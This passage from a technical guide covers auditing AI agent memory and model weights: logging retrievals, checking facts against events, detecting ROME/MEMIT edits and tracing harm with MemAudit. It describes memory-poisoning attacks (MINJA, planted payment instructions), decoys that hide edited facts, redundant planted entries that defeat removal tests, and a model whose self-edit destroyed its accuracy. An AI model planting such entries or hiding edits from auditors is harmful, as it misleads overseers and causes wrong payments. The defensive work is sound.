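If only 10 of the 10,000 items were attacks, the share for PromptArmor would fall to about 6%. Readers of an audit report therefore need the false positive rate and an assumed attack rate, as well as the detection rate, to judge the screen.

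The finance manager can avoid much of this problem by approving changes to suppliers' terms instead of every payment, because such changes are rare. The manager should also approve changes to bank details, and should check both kinds of change with a contact already on file, whether or not a screen has flagged them. Less important entries that are flagged can stay out of use until a second source supports them.

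### Logging what the framework retrieves

Leong's monitor could detect only the tools that the agent called. In many systems, the framework (the code around the model) searches the store and inserts the results into the context window before the model starts. HERMES, for example, loads its saved memory this way. The agent never calls a memory tool, so the retrieval doesn't appear in the log of tool calls.

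To test this case, Leong removed the agent's memory tools and had the framework insert the search results, including a false instruction. The attack succeeded in 33 of 40 trials with GPT-4.1 and 20 of 40 with GPT-4o. The tool log recorded no memory search in any of these successes, so an auditor who read only that log could wrongly conclude that memory had played no part.

A record of earlier memory writes helps only a little. In another test, where the false instruction also reached the agent without a memory call, the agent had saved something to memory before the harmful action in 24 of 28 successful attacks. But it had also done so before 22 of 33 harmless emails, a false positive rate of 66.7%.

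The framework itself therefore has to log what entered the context window, and add the query and the model call to each record. Leong notes that OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does, already has a category for retrieval. Lineage checks and tracing methods such as MemAudit need such a log, but it would not make the memory sequence a good detector, because harmless actions would still match that sequence.

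## Testing whether stored facts are supported and current

A store can hold false facts even if nobody has attacked it. If the consolidation step misreads the supplier's email of 12 May (E2), the resulting fact still has a valid signature, an authorised writer and a real source event. To find this kind of error, someone has to read the events and check whether they support the fact.

### Checking one fact against the events

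For the fact "supplier gives 45 days", the check has five steps:

1. State the fact in full, with its period and conditions: this supplier gives 45 days on all orders from 12 May.
2. Gather the events that bear on it, starting with the one it cites and then searching the event store for anything else about this supplier's terms.
3. Ask whether the events from before the program wrote the fact support every part of it.
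4. Look for other facts about the same terms over the same period.
5. Ask whether any later event has ended or changed the terms.

Steps 3 and 5 use different events because a fact can be well supported when the program writes it and go out of date later.

| What the events contain | Result for "45 days on all orders from 12 May" |
| --- | --- |
| E2 announces 45 days for all orders | Supported |
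| E2 asks whether 45 days might suit | Not enough evidence |
| E2 confirms that the terms stay at 30 days | Contradicted |
| E2 announces 45 days but keeps rush orders at 30 | Contradicted in one part |
| E2 announces 45 days, and an email of 3 August returns to 30 | Supported when written, out of date since 3 August |

Step 2 can fail if the supplier appears under several names. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory designs on 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. A design that recognised a subject by its exact full name returned the current value first for 97.2% of queries when every statement used that name. When later statements used short forms, the figure fell to 16.9%. A table of known aliases raised it to 77.6%. The purchasing assistant can avoid most of these failures by storing a supplier number with every event and fact.

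### Automatic tests of support and contradiction

A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. An automatic test uses a model to classify the events as entailing the fact, contradicting it or doing neither.

To test whether passages support a stored statement, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, use three yes-or-no questions. Is the statement definite enough to be true or false? Do the passages entail it? Do they entail its opposite? A fixed rule turns the answers into one of four labels: supported, contradicted, insufficient evidence or ambiguous. When the wording of the instructions changed, these answers were more stable (0.81 to 0.91) than labels that annotators chose directly (0.69 to 0.78).

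Dates are a common cause of false alarms. "30 days" and "45 days" look contradictory, but each was true at a different time. Liu and Zhao therefore count a passage as refuting a statement only if both concern the same subject, event and time frame, and treat a later change as an update. If the facts have start and end dates, code can apply part of this rule. Two different values for the same terms conflict only if their periods overlap:

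start of A < end of B, and start of B < end of A

Let A be "30 days", from 3 March to 12 May, and B be "45 days", from 12 May with no end date. The second condition is false because B starts on the day A ends, so there is no conflict. If the program had never closed the 30-day fact, both conditions would be true and the test would correctly report a fault.

Some contradictions are real, and the records cannot settle them. For example, the contract register might give 30 days while the finance manager says 45 for the same period. *SubtleMemory* (2026), a benchmark on closely related memories, includes such cases and accepts an answer only if it reports the conflict without picking a side. A test that always prefers the newer record would hide the dispute.

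Automatic tests also miss contradictions. In *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted 50 errors into guidelines for treating high blood pressure. Their system, MOSAIC, which compares each new entry with its closest neighbours in the store, detected 33, while six other memory systems detected between one and seven. MOSAIC ran on a newer model than the others, which may explain part of its lead, and the test did not measure false alarms. In about 60% of the misses, the conflicting entries were too far apart for the neighbour search to compare them. In the other misses, the wrong number was plausible, so a test should compare numbers with the source event.

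### Evidence outside the attached sources

A fact can be correct even if its cited source does not prove it on its own. E2 might contain only the words "our terms are now 45 days", while the invoice of 3 March (E1) shows which company uses that email address. An auditor who read only E2 could wrongly mark the fact as unsupported.

Liu and Zhao built DerivAudit, a framework for measuring how often this happens. They took 400 unedited memories that models had written from two sets of conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. They judged each memory first using only the passages it cited, then adding up to 12 more passages from before the memory was written. Older memories did not count as evidence, since they came from the same conversations.

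| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of these that the wider history supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| All memories supported by citations alone | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| All memories supported with the wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

Checking a memory against the wider conversation history can also reveal errors that are not apparent from the passages it cites. One memory stated that Tim had been learning the violin for about four months, and the cited passages seemed to support it. But the conversation showed that he had just started the violin and had been playing the piano again for four months.

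Between 17% and 21% of the memories remained unsupported after the wider search. A keyword search selected the extra passages and could have missed some evidence, so Liu and Zhao left a memory unresolved if the search reached its limit.

### Combining true statements into a false one

The violin memory joined two true statements incorrectly. To catch such errors, DerivAudit lists everything that must hold for a memory to be true. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence of the move, the job and the causal link between them. In another memory, a woman was actively building a sports academy with the support of her social network. In the original conversation, she only hoped to set one up, and her network was described as supportive in general, but not of the academy.

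Checking each claim in a memory separately can miss unsupported links between claims. In a set of 512 test records, this method caught 16.5% of unsupported links with Qwen3-30B and none with Gemma-4-31B. Judging the whole memory at once caught 60.8% with Qwen3-30B and 93.7% with Gemma-4-31B.

False combinations were harder to catch when the true pieces came from different parts of the history. In a separate set of matched examples, Qwen detected only 8.6% of these scattered combinations when it judged the whole memory, and 11.4% when it also had the list of requirements. When Liu and Zhao replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant ones of the same length, acceptance of the false memories fell from 65–88% to 0–10%. The plausible passages, not the amount of text, had therefore misled the model. Valid memories often need evidence from several places, but spreading out the evidence also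 makes false memories harder to reject. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox.

For a stored fact such as "the supplier extended its terms because of our June order", an auditor should look for a passage that gives the reason. An email about the terms and a record of the order are not enough.

### What strict admission discards

A builder could run these checks before saving a memory and reject any that fail. Liu and Zhao tested this on the 391 memories with a settled label (313 supported, 78 unsupported). The last column covers supported memories whose citations contained only part of the evidence.

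| Model and check | Unsupported memories admitted | Supported memories kept | Kept when evidence lay elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, citations only | 84.6% | 90.4% | 82.1% |
| Qwen, wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| Qwen, wider history and list of requirements | 76.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemma, citations only | 66.7% | 83.7% | 58.0% |
| Gemma, wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
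| Gemma, wider history and list of requirements | 59.0% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama, citations only | 83.3% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| Llama, wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama, wider history and list of requirements | 88.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |

Given only the citations, Gemma discarded 42% of the valid memories whose evidence was elsewhere. Providing the wider history prevented most of these errors for all three models, but it also led Gemma and Llama to admit more unsupported memories. Gemma with the list of requirements was the most selective check, but it still admitted 46 of the 78 unsupported memories and discarded 19 valid ones. Compared with no check, it reduced the share of unsupported memories in the store from 20% to about 14%.

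A longer checklist can also cause valid memories to fail. Liu and Zhao added four true statements to the checklist for each valid memory. Acceptance fell from 93.3% to 2.6% with Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% with Llama, but only from 99.4% to 98.1% with Qwen. A builder should therefore test any new checklist on facts known to be correct.

Rejecting a stored fact can also cause failures. On questions that depended on one memory, distorting it raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing it raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points. It is safer to keep a doubtful fact out of use, with the reason attached, until someone has checked it against the events than to reject it outright.

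These results come from mid-sized open-weight models, and stronger models might do better. The reference labels also came from models, but human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of the sample they checked.

### How often memory systems store and update facts correctly

DerivAudit starts from memories that a system has written, so it cannot count those it should have written but didn't. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in November 2025 and revised in January 2026, measures both the memories a system writes and those it misses. It simulates 20 users whose jobs, health and preferences change over the years. The Medium version has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user and 3,122 updates in total. The Long version adds unrelated conversations to reach about a million tokens per user.

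The benchmark tests three stages separately, with GPT-4o as the judge:

- Extraction recall is the share of expected facts that the system stored correctly. Extraction accuracy is the average correctness score of everything it stored.
- For updating, the benchmark counts correct, wrong and omitted updates as shares of all the updates the system should have made.
- For answering, it counts correct, wrong and omitted answers in the same way.

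| System, Medium version | Extraction recall | Extraction accuracy | Correct updates | Omitted updates | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Zep | Not measured | Not measured | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mem0 with graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
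| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |

Extraction accuracy was below 62% for every system measured. Zep has no extraction scores because its interface could not list all the memories from one session. On the Long version, Mem0 made 1.5% of updates correctly, compared with 37.4% for Zep and 65.3% for MemOS.

Chen and colleagues blame most omitted updates on extraction, because a system that never stored the old value has nothing to update. Wrong updates were rare, at 0.3% to 1.2%, partly because the systems attempted few updates. Memobase attempted fewer than 6% of updates and got nearly 10% of those wrong.

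When an agent fails to record an update, its fact store either keeps an old fact that still matches its source or has no fact on the subject. An audit that samples only stored facts will therefore miss many omissions. The auditor should also start from events, for example by listing every email that changes a supplier's terms and checking that the fact store reflects each change.

Six of HaluMem's nine authors work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS, the system with the best results. The data and code are public, but several later papers print identical scores for the older systems, so their tables do not independently confirm those scores. The Mem0 results also predate April 2026, when Mem0 changed its extraction method.

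Newer systems have passed the 62% ceiling. *MemReader* (2026) reports 95.7% extraction accuracy for a small model trained for the task, and MOSAIC reached 72.0%. High accuracy alone can mislead, because a system that stores very little makes few mistakes. In the comparison in *TRUSTMEM* (2026), AtomMem had the highest accuracy but missed most useful memories.

Updating remains difficult. On the Medium version, TRUSTMEM made 46.8% of updates correctly even though it checks every change to memory, and MOSAIC made 55.8%. On the Long version, MOSAIC made 83.3% of updates correctly, although its extraction accuracy was only 37.3%. A system can also extract facts well but update them poorly. *DeltaMem* (2026) reports that LightMem scored 70.8 for extraction, compared with 57.3 for Mem0, but made only 7.4% of updates correctly.

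An agent can also fail to retrieve a correct fact from its store. In an audit of 763 HaluMem examples, *SAGE* (2026) found that the store always contained the needed memories, but the top ten results included at least one of them in only 21.8% of cases. HaluMem's update test retrieves ten memories, so it could count a correct update as omitted if the search ranked it below tenth.

### When a later event overtakes a fact

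The hardest updates to notice never mention the old fact. A supplier might announce that it has joined a larger group and will invoice on the group's standard terms, without mentioning 45 days. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes.

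The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall, and most memory systems scored below 10%. Newer models would probably do better. The wording of the question made a large difference. When a change affected the same attribute as the old fact, Gemini recognised in 92% of cases that the fact was outdated if asked directly, but rejected it in only 30% if the question assumed it was still true. An auditor who uses a model should therefore ask "Which terms apply now?" rather than "Is this payment correct under the 45-day terms?"

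The main difficulty was recognizing that an old fact needed an update, rather than finding it. When LightMem processed new evidence, it retrieved the old evidence in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. Chao and colleagues' own design, CUPMem, searches for older memories that a new event might affect and marks each as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. With GPT-4o mini, it raised the score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

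A filter that uses less compute would miss many of these cases. *MEMOIR* (2026) considers retiring an old fact only if its wording is very similar to the new one and a simple detector finds signs of a conflict. A model then judges whether the new fact replaces the old one, which came later, and whether both could be true. If at least two of these three judgments favor retiring the old fact, the system retires it but keeps it in the store. The supplier's announcement about joining a group would probably never reach this model, because its wording is too different from "supplier gives 45 days".

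Once a program has identified an outdated fact, the memory system still has to show the agent that it is outdated. In Murshed's test, similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of queries. Sorting the top results by date put the current version first in 92.5% of cases but left the older version in the results. Without visible dates, sorting lowered one model's accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9%. With the year shown next to each statement, accuracy was about 96% whether or not the results were sorted. Graphiti marked most of the outdated facts correctly, but its default search did not use the marks. That search returned the current value first in 34.7% of cases, compared with 83.3% when Murshed ranked the valid facts first.

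### Withdrawing conclusions that rest on a changed fact

Some stored facts are inferred from others. For example, the assistant might use an invoice date of 1 June and payment terms of 45 days to work out and store a due date of 16 July, then store a plan to pay on that day. If the terms are wrong, the due date and the plan are wrong too.

Truth maintenance systems addressed this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace the idea to a 1979 design by Jon Doyle that stores each belief with its justification. When a belief fails, the system withdraws every conclusion that depended on it and has no other justification, then does the same for whatever depended on those conclusions. Withdrawing "45 days" would remove the due date and then the payment plan, unless the invoice itself stated 16 July.

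In a 1986 version, Johan de Kleer labelled each belief with the sets of assumptions that support it, so that several possibilities can coexist. During a dispute over payment terms, the assistant could store two due dates, 1 July if the terms are 30 days and 16 July if they are 45. The related AGM theory, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, sets out rules for changing beliefs no more than new information requires, so a change in payment terms should not affect the supplier's address.

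PACMI applies dependency tracking to agent memory. It marks facts as active, needing verification, historical only or superseded instead of deleting them. After a change of terms, it would mark "45 days" as superseded, the due date as needing verification and the payment plan as historical only. In a test with 300 questions, removing this chain of updates increased the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, though the difference could be due to chance. The benchmark also supplied the dependency links, which a real program would have to find.

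Tether, a system from October 2026, itself finds and records what each stored result depends on, and shows the result as unsettled if any part of that chain fails. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with simulated agents that check software before publishing it. For example, a library might pass because the model it uses has a valid signing key. If the owner later revokes that key, the announcement names only the key, and the library's stored result remains "passed". Agents with an ordinary fact memory published 62% of the items that had failed for such indirect reasons. Agents using Tether published 0.3% and made 37% fewer checks than agents that verified everything.

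These results depend on complete links. When the conversation mentioned a dependency in a different session from the check, Tether's rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. In that test, agents published 1 of 370 failing items with a complete chain, but 40 of 81 with a missing link. *MemShift* (2026) similarly warns that a log of what a program read only approximates what a conclusion depends on. Too many links also cause unnecessary rechecks.

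*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) proposes that each revision should cover everything that depends on the changed sources or on a check that failed last time. Otherwise, if the assistant could not confirm a due date in June, it might leave that date out of a July revision prompted by another supplier's new terms.

The purchasing assistant can avoid the problem with due dates by not storing them. Code can calculate each one from the invoice date and the terms in force on that date, and will give the same result every time. Code cannot redo a check of bank details, so the assistant should store the evidence the check relied on, such as the phone number used to confirm the account. It should repeat the check if that evidence changes or is missing from the record.

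## Checking knowledge held in the model's weights

The checks described so far examine records outside the model. An agent also relies on its model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. These hold much of its general knowledge, such as what an invoice is and how many days June has. Weights don't store facts as separate entries with dates and sources, so an auditor cannot look up a fact in them.

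### User facts trained into an adapter

Some designs deliberately train facts about a user or a field into the weights. In *PRIME*, Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025) gave each user an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model's own. Their main test used Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The model had to pick, from about 48 replies, the one that persuaded a particular person. The scores average four ranking measures, and higher is better.

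| What the model had about the person | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| Recent discussions in the context window | 26.9 | 25.5 |
| Text profile | 27.1 | 26.8 |
| Adapter trained on the person's discussions | 29.2 | 28.1 |
| Adapter trained on the task itself | 31.2 | 30.2 |

Much of the best adapter's lead came from training on the task itself. Training on the discussions alone gained 2.6 points with Llama and almost nothing with Qwen.

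Using the wrong person's data lowered the scores, most of all when that person had a similar history. If the purchasing assistant had an adapter for each supplier, confusing two similar suppliers could therefore do more harm than confusing two very different ones. The program should log which adapter it loads for each call.

An outside fact store is easier to audit in every respect:

| Job | Facts in the weights | Facts in an outside store |
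| --- | --- | --- |
| Update a fact | Retrain or edit, then retest other behaviour | Add a version and close the old one |
| Find its source | At best, a list of everything used in training | A source event for each fact |
| Delete it | Retrain without it, or delete a whole adapter | Delete the entry and whatever derives from it |
| Inspect it | Question the model | Read the entry |

Training each user's information into a separate adapter makes deletion simpler, because the program can remove all of it by deleting one file. This no longer works if the program merges the adapter into the main weights and keeps no earlier copy.

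AI models are not yet much help in reading weights directly. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave models pairs of adapters as plain text and asked which one was malicious. The frontier model Astra chose correctly in 23 of 32 cases and Qwen3.8-27B in 14, while guessing would average 16. Neither model could describe the malicious behaviour.

### How ROME changes one fact

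Knowledge editing changes a fact in the weights without retraining the model. For example, an editor could change a model's completion of "The chancellor of Germany is" from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, does this by altering one matrix, W, in a middle layer. When the model reads the subject, here Germany, the matrix receives a vector k and outputs Wk, which influences what the model recalls. ROME finds an output v that leads to the new answer and adds a correction to the matrix:

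W′ = W + r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where r = v − Wk

If the input is k again, the terms with C cancel, so W′k = Wk + r = v. The matrix C summarises the vectors that ordinary text produces and keeps the correction small for them.

Among later methods, MEMIT edits many facts at once across several layers, and AlphaEdit further limits the effect of edits on other knowledge. MEND and MALMEN train a separate network to compute the weight changes.

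General benchmarks can easily miss an edit. In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), injecting false facts with ROME lowered Llama3-8B-Instruct's scores on four general tests by at most 1.3 points.

The old fact usually survives the edit. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that ROME and MEMIT add a strong signal that overrides the original answer. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer rose from 0.045 before a ROME edit to 0.87 after it. For each model and method, they trained a single mask that switched off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer. The mask made the model prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of the edits it was not trained on. An auditor can therefore look for unusually high confidence in one answer and for related answers that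 still reflect the old fact.

### What a matching file hash proves

As with a stored entry, a matching hash proves that the weight file is the one whose hash the builder recorded. Any edit to the file changes the hash, including edits that no detector would find. But the hash covers only the file, as these cases show:

| What happened | Hash of the main weight file |
| --- | --- |
| An intruder edited one fact in the approved file | Differs |
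| An engineer converted the file to a more compact number format | Differs |
| The publisher trained in a false fact before release | Matches |
| The server loads an unapproved adapter as well | Matches |
| Someone added a false fact to the prompt | Matches |
| A fact changed in the world after training | Matches |

The auditor should therefore also hash the adapters, the prompt templates and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. The program that loads the model should compute the hashes, because the server may not be using the approved file on disk.

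Legitimate retraining changes an adapter's hash, so each approved version needs a signed record with the hashes of the new and previous files, the training data and the name of the person who approved it. A company that rents a model through an online service usually can't hash the weights, so it has to rely on the provider's word and its own tests.

### Subtracting a reference copy

If a hash differs and the auditor has the approved file, subtracting one set of weights from the other shows which matrices changed. For edits made with ROME and similar methods, the difference can also reveal which subjects the edited facts were about. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identifies these subjects using the vector k, which represents the subject and is contained in each correction. The number of independent patterns in the difference gives the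 number of edited facts. The auditor then checks which names on a candidate list produce vectors that fit those patterns.

This method found 93% to 100% of the edited subjects in batches of 10 to 100 edits on three models. Comparing only the two models' output probabilities found 43% to 96% in batches of 100. Both methods need a list of candidate names that includes the edited subjects. For the purchasing assistant, the supplier list is an obvious place to start.

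An editor can disguise the subjects by mixing in decoys. In a test with MEMIT, this moved the true subjects from an average rank of 51 to 394 in the list of suspects, and the edits still worked. Decoys do not hide that the weights changed, so the auditor would still know to reject the file.

Subtraction reveals less about ordinary training, which makes small changes throughout the weights. For regularly retrained models, *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) proposes comparing each update with earlier clean ones and flagging any update that doesn't fit their pattern. The method is for networks that sort inputs into classes, so a builder would have to adapt it to a language model and test it again.

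### Asking the same questions after every change

An auditor can also ask each version of the model a fixed set of questions. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes three measures for judging an edit that also suit an audit. Efficacy is whether the model gives the new answer to the original question, generalisation is whether it still gives that answer when the wording changes, and specificity is whether unrelated answers stay the same. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) also turns the edited fact into a statement and asks the model whether the statement is true.

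Suppose the assistant's adapter has learned that a supplier gives 45 days. The set could include:

| Question | Expected answer | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What are this supplier's payment terms? | 45 days | The fact itself |
| How long do we have to pay this supplier? | 45 days | Another wording |
| True or false: this supplier gives 30 days. | False | Whether the model rejects the old value |
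| When is its invoice of 1 June due? | 16 July | A consequence |
| What are another supplier's terms? | As before | Side effects |

The auditor should turn off random sampling in the model's output, and save the probabilities the model assigns as well as its answers. The main limit is that the questions cover only some of the facts. If an intruder alters one of 10,000 facts at random and the questions cover 500, they have only a 5% chance of including the altered fact. The auditor should therefore concentrate the questions on facts that could cause a wrong payment if altered, and keep the questions from the people who train the model.

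Authorised changes need the same test. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit to itself that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%.

### Detecting edits without a reference copy

Without the original file, an auditor has to look for traces of editing in the model itself. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to detect these traces, using 126 examples, half of them edited facts. For each example, they prompted an edited model for a fact and recorded its internal state at the last word of the prompt and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next word.

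*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), by largely the same team, describes how to trace and reverse an edit using only the model's weights. To trace an edit, the team retrained other parts of the model to output the edited answer when given the altered matrix, without knowing the question. To reverse one, they split the altered matrix into components and removed the largest, where a strong edit tends to end up.

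The next table gives the ranges across models. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged facts that had been edited) with recall (the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged). Guessing would score about 50%.

| Editing method | Detection (F1) | Edited answer recovered | Original answer restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 91–98% | 91–99% | 63–95% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% | 66–91% | 55–75% |
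| MEND | 54–81% | Over 99% | Over 70% |
| MALMEN | 62–76% | Not tested | Not tested |
| AlphaEdit | Not tested | 2–3% | 64–81% |

Tracing failed on AlphaEdit even when the training examples came from AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit leaving a weaker trace of the new answer. The reversal figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best number of components to remove, which an auditor could not know without the original model.

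The auditor also needs to know the editing method to rely on the classifier. It worked on fine-tuned versions of the same model, but with MALMEN edits it could fail on a new set of facts, where F1 fell to 26% on one model and 7% on another. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* likewise found that such detectors need training for each editing method and generalise poorly to unseen ones. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that a model has not been edited by an unknown method.

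A newer detector, described in *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026), needs neither training nor a reference copy. It splits the same question into pieces in different ways before the model reads it. An unedited model often gives the same answer however the question is split. In edited models, 38.6% of the alternative splits brought back the old answer, so a changing answer is a sign of editing. The detector's F1 averaged 84.2% across five models and six editing methods. The return of old answers also matters for deletion requests, because personal data can remain recoverable after an edit that seems to remove them.

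False alarms limit the detector's use as a general screen. On one set of facts, it caught 87.2% of edits to Llama 3 and wrongly flagged 15.2% of unedited facts. If an auditor checked 1,000 facts and 5 were edited, the detector would catch about 4 of the edits and raise about 151 false alarms. Baser and colleagues excluded fine-tuning changes from the main test, and found that these suppress the old answer more effectively.

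An edit can also be made through the prompt, without changing the weights. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) detected such edits from the ten highest output probabilities, with F1 above 80% on three models. An auditor with access to the logged prompt should read it first.

### Removing a bad edit

The safest repair is to reload the approved file and repeat any later authorised changes. Reversing edits is a fallback for when no such file exists. Removing the largest components also removes good edits, so Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to weaken only the parts of those components that belong to chosen edits (*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*).

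Researchers made 100 edits and reversed 50. With ROME on Llama 3, the model matched its original answer on 76% of the reversed facts and kept 84% of the other edits, compared with 31% when they removed the components entirely. With MEMIT, selective reversal achieved only 59% and 55% on the same two measures. The method also needs a list of the bad edits from one of the detectors above.

### When the weights and the fact store disagree

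Suppose someone trained the assistant's adapter in April, when the supplier gave 30 days, and since 12 May the fact store has listed 45 days. The model might still answer 30, even with the newer fact in its context window.

*PRIME* offers only indirect evidence on how often memory held in the weights conflicts with a model's other memory. Adding recent discussions to the task-trained adapter lowered the average score for two of six models and raised it for four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two memories may have conflicted, but did not count how often that happened. The lower scores could also have come from irrelevant discussions distracting the model.

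A builder can use two tests to check whether the model answers from its memory store or its weights. In the first, the builder picks 50 facts that the model states correctly without help, gives it a dated entry that contradicts each one, and counts how often the answer follows the entry. In the second, the builder picks facts that only the store should supply, removes their entries, and counts how often the model gives a figure anyway. The second test matters because, if a search fails, the assistant could use an old figure from its weights without anyone noticing.

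For payments, code should read the terms from the fact store and stop if the entry is missing, so that the number never comes from the weights. Facts that may change, or that someone may ask to have deleted, should stay out of the adapter.

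## Tracing a harmful action to the memories behind it and repairing the store

An audit can also start from a bad outcome. Suppose the agreed payment terms are 45 days, but the purchasing assistant pays the supplier's 1 June invoice on 11 June, 35 days early. Something in the store, the prompt or the model made the assistant use 10 days instead. The auditor has to find the cause, remove it along with anything the agent derived from it, and keep the rest of the memory usable.

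### Six steps after a wrong payment

1. Freeze the store. Stop all writes, including scheduled consolidation, and copy both stores, the search index and the logs. Until the repair is finished, a person approves each payment.
2. Recover what the agent read. The retrieval log gives the exact entries. Without one, the auditor can rerun the search on a copy of the store as it was on 11 June, though the results may differ.
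3. Replay the decision with entries removed, using the same model and prompt and a dummy payment tool that sends no money.
4. Rank the suspects and check the highest against their source events.
5. Repair the store.
6. Test again in a new session, with the repaired store loaded.

Step 3 should begin with two replays. The first removes nothing and confirms that the mistake happens again. The second removes every retrieved entry. If the assistant still uses 10 days without them, the figure probably comes from the prompt, the code or the model's weights, and cleaning the memory won't help.

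### How MemAudit scores each entry

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, published in May 2026, set out a way to do steps 3 and 4. It needs a harm test h, which gives 1 for a harmful result and 0 otherwise. For each entry m that the agent retrieved, the program deletes m, repeats the search and the decision, and calculates:

influence(m) = h(original result) − h(result without m)

m scores 1 if the early payment disappears when m is removed, and 0 if nothing changes. The program adds up these scores over all the harmful events under investigation.

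The harm test works better if it counts any result other than a payment on 16 July as harmful. If it checks only whether the assistant paid early, the invoice will look like the cause, because without the invoice the assistant pays nothing.

The second score covers the whole store, including entries that no harmful event retrieved. A small model judges how far each entry contradicts the entries most similar to it:

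anomaly(m) = sum over similar entries n of contradiction(m, n) × similarity(m, n)

After rescaling both scores, the program combines them with a weight α, which Tan and colleagues set to 0.6:

suspicion(m) = α × influence(m) + (1 − α) × anomaly(m)

Suppose a stored note says "supplier gives 10 days". Removing it prevents eight wrong payments, and removing the most influential entry prevents ten, so its rescaled influence is 0.8. If its anomaly score is 0.5, the result is:

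0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68

This number is a ranking score, not a 68% probability that the note is false. The program scores all entries against the same frozen store before removing any, so deletions can't distort the scores.

The anomaly score, like a consistency check before writing, does not show which of two contradictory entries is wrong, so a correct update can score as high as a false entry. An entry with no similar neighbours scores zero, even if it is false.

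### When either of two entries is enough

Removing one entry at a time fails if the store contains a spare. Suppose an attacker has planted two notes, A and B, that both give 10 days:

| Removed | Terms the assistant uses | Harm | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 days | 1 | |
| A | 10 days, from B | 1 | 0 |
| B | 10 days, from A | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 45 days | 0 | 1 for the pair |

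Both notes score zero for influence, although together they caused the payment. Their suspicion scores then depend on the anomaly score alone and cannot exceed 0.4.

Testing entries in pairs would expose A and B, but the number of replays grows quickly, from 10 for five entries to 190 for twenty. The auditor can use fewer replays by starting with entries whose sources they have already confirmed and adding the others back one at a time. A and B would each bring the mistake back. This method misses false entries that do harm only in combination, so a careful auditor tests both by removing entries and by adding them back.

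Randomness in the model can also make replay results misleading. If the assistant makes the mistake in only 70% of replays, a single run without a harmless entry has a 30% chance of avoiding the mistake, which would make that entry appear to be the cause. Each replay therefore needs several repetitions.

To test whether an entry influenced the original payment, an auditor can delete it from the logged context window and replay the decision. To test whether removing the entry would prevent the next mistake, the auditor should delete it from the store and search again before the replay, because another false entry may take its place in the results. Tan and colleagues used the logged entries when available and otherwise searched again.

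### MemAudit's results and their limits

The tests used MINJA, the attack that plants false records through ordinary queries. In the question test, the planted records contained instructions to shift the agent's multiple-choice answer whenever a question included the word "food". In the shopping test, they steered the agent toward one brand's product when a user asked for a toothbrush, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the purchase. For comparison, three simpler methods deleted the same number of entries as MemAudit. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

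| Test and model | Before | Random deletion | Most retrieved deleted | Most contradictory deleted | MemAudit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 49.0% | 52.0% | 58.0% | 0% |
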